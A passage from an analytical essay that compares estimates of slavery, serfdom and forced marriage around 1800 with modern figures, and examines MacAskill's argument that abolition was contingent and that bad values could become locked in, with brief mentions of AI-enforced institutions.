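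A stricter definition would lower the modern estimate. Bales favours the definition in the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926, which is a condition in which someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership" over a person. This can apply where ownership has no legal basis, because the test is who controls the person and profits from the work. The ILO can count both a woman whom a trafficker sells to a brothel and a builder whose employer owes him two months' pay as forced labourers, but the 1926 definition fits the woman much better.

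### Forced marriage in both periods

Hochschild's figure has no separate category for forced marriage, which makes up 44 percent of the modern total. The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to remove forced marriage from the modern total. That leaves 27.6 million people today, or 0.35 percent of the world's population. The fall since 1800 then looks larger than it does with MacAskill's number.

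The alternative is to add forced marriage to the figure for 1800, but there seems to be no count of forced marriages then. The present-day estimate by the ILO, Walk Free and IOM counts people who said that someone had forced them to marry, that they had not consented, and that they were still in the marriage. Historians cannot produce a matching count for 1800 because they cannot question the people concerned. The present-day estimate excludes arranged marriages to which both partners consented, and it misses many child marriages because the data are too poor.

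Rough limits are still possible. If forced marriage had been as common in 1800 as it is now, at 2.8 people per thousand, it would have affected about 2.5 million of the 900 million people then alive. That is surely too low, since parents and masters had much more control over marriage, and the Chinese serfs whom Hess describes needed permission to marry. For a very high figure, suppose that 40 percent of people were married and every wife had married against her will. That would be 180 million women, a fifth of humanity. The 40 percent is a guess, and the second assumption is false, because many women chose their husbands or agreed to a match.

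Adding all 180 million wives to the broadest and highest count of bondage, 322 million, gives 502 million people, or 56 percent of humanity. That is still below the claimed three-quarters, even though it counts every enslaved or serf wife twice.

### Share and absolute number

The table compares the counts for 1800 with the 2021 estimates, using a world population of 900 million in 1800 and 7.8 billion in 2021. The second row includes debt bondage and China's hereditary servile groups, and the third adds the forced marriages just described. The last row is deliberately biased against finding progress, since it counts only slaves in 1800 but everyone in modern slavery today, with Walby and Francis's increase.

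| Counted in 1800 | Millions | Counted today | Millions | Fall in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaves only | 24 to 86 | Forced labour | 27.6 | 8- to 27-fold |
| Slaves, private serfs, debt bondage and similar | 56 to 207 | Forced labour | 27.6 | 18- to 65-fold |
| The same, plus forced marriage | 59 to 387 | Forced labour and forced marriage | 49.6 | 10- to 68-fold |
| Slaves only | 24 to 86 | All modern slavery, with the increase | 65 | 3- to 11-fold |

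The share falls in every row, and in the comparisons that treat both periods alike it falls at least eightfold. The fall disappears only if one widens the definition for today but not for 1800. Ball's 200 million, for example, is 2.6 percent of humanity, about the same as the lowest share for slaves in 1800, but this comparison counts today's child labourers and leaves out the farm children of 1800, most of whom also worked. The fall is still much smaller than in MacAskill's figures, which drop 150-fold, from 75 percent to 0.5 percent. A drop from between a tenth and a quarter to 0.35 percent is roughly 30- to 70-fold.

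The change in absolute numbers is less certain than the change in share, because the world has nearly nine times as many people as in 1800. Even if the number in bondage had stayed the same, the share would have fallen by almost 90 percent. The 27.6 million people in forced labour today are slightly more than the lowest estimate of the number of slaves in 1800 and about a third of the highest. If the 1800 count also includes private serfs and people in debt bondage, the number has fallen by at least half. This is probably the better comparison, because the modern estimate includes debt bondage and would include most serfs.

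The popular claim that there are more slaves now than ever before could be true only if it counts everyone in forced labour today but excludes serfs and debtors from past totals. Estimates for two dates more than two centuries apart also do not establish a steady decline, especially given the forced labour of the twentieth century.

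## MacAskill's argument from abolition to value lock-in

MacAskill is less interested in how far bondage fell than in whether it had to fall. In *What We Owe the Future* he argues that slavery could have survived into the modern world, and that bad values could therefore last for a very long time. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Slavery was widespread for thousands of years, and most free people accepted it.
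2. Organised abolitionism grew out of the work of particular people and out of particular events.
3. Economic change alone does not explain why the abolitionists won.
4. So the world could have reached today's level of technology with slavery still legal.
5. So the values that prevail when lock-in becomes possible could persist, whether they are good or bad.

Contingency is the degree to which an outcome depended on particular events. It is one of three quantities that MacAskill multiplies to judge the long-term importance of a change. The other two, as Michael Plant (2023) explains in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, are significance, or how much better or worse the change makes the world on average, and persistence, or how long it lasts. A reform that would have come ten years later anyway scores low on contingency, however good it is.

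Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values, or a narrow range of them, persists for an extremely long time. MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not once it has set. The comparison assumes that values are still easy to change and will later harden. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls this assumption contentious. In the book, MacAskill treats artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, as the most likely cause of lock-in, because whoever controlled it might keep their values in force indefinitely. In his notes, he puts the chance of lock-in at more than 10 percent this century and more than 80 percent eventually, if civilisation survives that long.

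MacAskill also roughly estimates how often slavery would have survived. He thinks it more likely than not that in between ten and ninety reruns of history, apparently out of a hundred, slaves would make up at least 1 percent of the world's population at today's level of technology. The range is wide, and the 1 percent threshold is low, since estimates of modern slavery already come to 0.64 percent. His definition of slavery also covers people whom others treat as property without legal backing, so a rerun could meet the threshold even if every country had banned slavery.

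### Why there was a movement at all

People could accept slavery and still see something wrong with it. Christopher Leslie Brown, the Columbia University historian on whom MacAskill relies most, says in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* that almost every moral or religious system has described slavery as "against nature" in some form. People found reasons to practise it anyway. For Brown, the puzzle is why anyone organised against slavery, since disapproval had existed for centuries without producing a movement.

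The organising began among Quakers in North America, some of whom issued an antislavery petition at Germantown, near Philadelphia, in 1688. Benjamin Lay, the campaigner MacAskill admires most, had kept a shop in Barbados, where he whipped hungry slaves for stealing food. He felt guilty and turned against slavery. He later staged protests at Quaker meetings, and used a bladder of blood in one of them.

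In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Brown explains why such people could prevail among the Quakers. The Quakers had no priesthood that could silence dissenters, and their pacifism conflicted with the violence of slavery. Many also lived in northern colonies where slaves usually made up 5 or 10 percent of the population, so they saw slavery at first hand but could question it without threatening the whole economy. In Barbados, where the economy depended on slavery, other Quakers quickly silenced the dissenters.

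By the 1770s the Quakers were expelling members who kept slaves, but this rule applied only to Quakers. The American Revolution gave them a wider audience. When colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, the Quaker pamphleteer Anthony Benezet asked why slaves did not have the same rights. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side proposed to free anyone, but both treated slavery as something to be blamed for, so opposing it became a way to show virtue. Thomas Clarkson then thought of a national campaign against the slave trade and made it his life's work.

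In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argues that none of this followed inevitably from enlightened opinion or economic change. Had the American colonies stayed in the empire, the planters would have been a larger interest group, and British politicians would have had good reason to avoid provoking them by raising the subject of slavery. The campaign also needed luck later. The ministry that ended the British slave trade in 1807 came to power for unrelated reasons and lasted about a year. The Reform Act of 1832, also passed for unrelated reasons, widened the electorate and produced a Parliament more willing to free the slaves.

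Brown's claim is narrower than the one MacAskill builds on it. Brown once called the movement a historical accident, but MacAskill reports that he has since withdrawn the word "accident" because abolition had many causes. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the unlikely step was the start of a movement, and he thinks laws against slavery became far more likely once one existed. He also says that without abolition slavery could have continued into the early twentieth century, which is still well before the present.

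The historian Matthew Wyman-McCarthy, in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, also notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, whereas MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. Either kind of contingency would mean that abolition could have failed. But Brown's kind is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to change values on purpose, because it depends on events, such as a revolution, that campaigners cannot arrange.

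### Whether industry would have ended slavery anyway

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped start British industry, and that industrial Britain then abandoned slavery because the West Indian plantations were in decline.

Drescher disputed the claim of decline in *Econocide* (1977). He found that British sugar consumption rose by more than a third between 1787 and 1805–06, and that Britain's share of North Atlantic sugar imports rose from 27 to 39 percent. On these figures, Parliament banned the slave trade while the market it served was growing. Ending slavery itself was also expensive. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whom MacAskill cites, calculated that British consumers paid 48 percent more for sugar in the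 first four years of freedom than in the last four years of slavery. The government also paid the planters £20 million in compensation.

Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, a critique of the book and of effective altruism, objects that MacAskill dismisses Williams and ignores capitalism. It adds that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill took Blackburn's name from a list by another historian, David Brion Davis, which he quotes in a note. The objection about Williams and capitalism has some merit as a criticism of MacAskill's history, but it barely weakens his argument. Slavery may well have helped to finance industry, as Hochschild reminded MacAskill in correspondence, but the argument only requires that economic decline did not bring about abolition.

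However, Drescher's figures cannot show that an industrial society would have kept slavery for another two centuries. Brown doubts that machines would have ended slavery, because slaves have also worked as servants, soldiers and officials, and owners have exploited them sexually. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave slavery up because it was no longer profitable. But he says historians have not settled how abolition and industrialisation are connected. If he had to argue for a connection, he would point to the extension of the vote to people who had enough money to qualify but not enough to own slaves. That could have made abolition likely while slavery was still profitable.

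Industrial states brought forced labour back on a huge scale in the twentieth century. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers during the Second World War, roughly three-quarters of them civilians. MacAskill says Soviet forced labour peaked in 1946 at six million people, or 8 percent of the working population. Neither government restored a market in hereditary slaves, but both cases are good evidence against the idea that moral progress never reverses. They are weaker evidence that slavery could have lasted, because military defeat ended the German system within a few years and the Soviet camps shrank after Stalin died.

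### What the three-quarters figure contributes

None of these steps depends on three-quarters of humanity having lived in bondage. MacAskill cites that figure in his first chapter as a sign of progress. He discusses abolition in the third chapter, where his definition of slavery excludes serfdom and indentured servitude (note 3.1), so the two chapters are about different groups of people.

If the figure is much too high, that does not affect the argument about contingency. Slaves alone made up perhaps 3 to 10 percent of humanity around 1800, but slavery was still lawful and accepted across much of the world. The evidence about Quakers, the American Revolution and sugar does not depend on whether China had three million serfs or a hundred million. However, the progress described in the first chapter would be smaller.

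MacAskill's argument would be weaker if the figure were right. The figure would put 675 million people in bondage, of whom at most 86 million were slaves on the count given earlier. At least 87 percent would then have been serfs, debtors or others whom the British campaign was not trying to free, so abolitionism would explain less of the decline in bondage than if the total were lower.

The Russian case is also hard to reconcile with Note 3.1. MacAskill defines slaves as people "so unfree as to be in some significant ways treated as property", whatever the law calls them. Russian landlords bought and sold their serfs, so serfs would meet this definition, although he then excludes serfdom by name. The two Russian emancipation acts of the 1860s freed about 45 million people, more than ten times the number of slaves in the Americas around 1800. If even the privately owned half of them were slaves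 by his definition, one of the largest emancipations in history took place without a mass campaign like Britain's.

### Serf emancipation as a second case

European states freed their serfs between 1771 and 1864, according to O'Rourke's list of dates. Savoy and Baden did so before the London campaign began in 1787. He argues that in the larger states, serfdom ended only when a crisis overcame the nobility's resistance.

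| Where | Year | What forced the change |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1789 | Peasant risings during a collapse of royal authority |
| Switzerland | 1798 | French armies |
| Prussia | 1807 | Crushing defeat by Napoleon |
| Austria | 1848 | Revolution |
| Russia | 1861 | Defeat in the Crimean War |

These emancipations owed little to the British campaign. O'Rourke does not credit the campaign with any role in them. The French Revolution, which did much to end serfdom, set the campaign back in the 1790s by making reform look dangerous.

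The serf emancipations were not independent of one another, though. French armies carried emancipation abroad, Prussia reformed because France had beaten it, and Alexander II of Russia discussed his plans with Prussian experts in 1857. The emancipations were also linked to the ideas behind antislavery. Enlightenment writers attacked serfdom and slavery together, and the Russian author Alexander Radishchev compared the grain his country's serfs grew with the coffee American slaves produced. Serf emancipation and the abolition of slavery are therefore more like parts of one process than separate experiments.

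Even so, serf emancipation weakens the case that abolition was contingent. MacAskill writes that if different groups of liberal thinkers had turned against slavery independently, that would be strong evidence that liberal ideas made abolition likely. He finds little of this in France, where the organised campaign took its lead from Britain. But by the later eighteenth century the rulers of Prussia, Austria and Russia had all accepted that serfdom should end, and they had not learned this from British campaigners.

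Their opinions achieved little without a crisis. Joseph II of Austria issued a decree in 1789 that would have abolished serfdom, but the nobility threatened rebellion and he repealed many of his reforms. After defeating Napoleon, Russia kept serfdom for another 46 years. O'Rourke thinks it could have continued for decades after 1857 if Alexander had not intervened. The dates of abolition therefore look highly contingent, but abolition itself was not necessarily so. Wars and revolutions were common in Europe, and serfdom was unlikely to survive several more centuries of them once rulers wanted to end it.

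The lesson applies only partly to slavery. Rulers had reasons to protect peasants who paid taxes and served in their armies, but much less reason to protect slaves on distant plantations. Serfdom's defenders also had no ideology as powerful as the one slaveholders developed in the American South. The history of serfdom makes it more likely that slavery would eventually have ended without the British abolitionists, but it does not show that it would have ended by now.

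### How long a delay the argument needs

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, and Logos objects that MacAskill mentions this only in passing while telling Lay's story at length, though in his notes he credits the revolution in Haiti and the risings in Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831 with helping the British campaign. Slaves resisted wherever there was slavery, so if resistance could end it, abolition was less contingent and depended less on a few Quakers.

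Many slaves escaped or founded free communities, but the rebels of Saint-Domingue were exceptional in destroying a major slave colony, and they did so while France was in revolution. French peasants had rebelled many times before 1789 without ending serfdom. In both cases, revolt seems to have needed a political crisis to succeed.

A deeper difficulty is that abolition spread across the world in a single wave, as MacAskill acknowledges, so nobody can observe how often it would happen if history were rerun. There are a few earlier attempts to compare it with. Wang Mang, who had seized the Chinese throne, abolished slavery in AD 17 to weaken landowning families, but it later returned. This suggests that a decree without broad support may not last, though ancient China is a poor guide to an industrial society. Brown says that nobody can prove or disprove what would have happened without the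 abolitionists, and MacAskill's range of ten to ninety reruns is not much more definite.

Plant finds it hard to believe that abolition would never have come. He points out that many people arrived at ideas about women's rights, gay rights and animal rights at around the same time, and guesses that any one campaigner changed the date by decades. Even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, he adds, that is a short time for a book that claims to take a million-year view. In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly accepts that the abolitionists ended slavery sooner, but asks whether it would otherwise have lasted until 1950, or until today.

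Plant's 300 years would be enough for MacAskill's argument. Without the abolitionists, slavery would have to last only until lock-in became possible, not for a million years. Three hundred years after Britain's emancipation act of 1833 is 2133, and MacAskill thinks lock-in could well happen before 2100. A world on course to abolish slavery in 2133 might lock in its values first. If the delay were only a few decades, however, slavery would already be gone. The argument therefore needs a delay of about two centuries or more, and there is little evidence for one that long. Brown's remark about the early twentieth century concerns a much shorter delay.

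The argument also requires lock-in to be a real prospect, and Plant suspects that the appeal to advanced AI is special pleading by people who want their own time to be special. MacAskill has since described "lock-in escape velocity", in which a short period of entrenchment turns into a longer one, in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025). His example begins with the leaders of a world government securing their own power. If he is right, a bad system could become locked in without being permanent from the start.

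His essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2025, considers what could make such effects last. His summary of it, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists possibilities including institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, a global concentration of power and the settlement of space. He is not very confident that any of them will happen, but he expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

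Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) also argue in *Convergence and Compromise* that past moral progress is weak evidence that people will eventually agree on the right values, partly because that progress may have been contingent. The end of serfdom gives slightly more reason for optimism, since rulers who had no part in the British campaign against slavery came to reject a similar institution. But these rulers were reading many of the same authors as the British campaigners, and most of them freed no serfs until a war or revolution forced them to.
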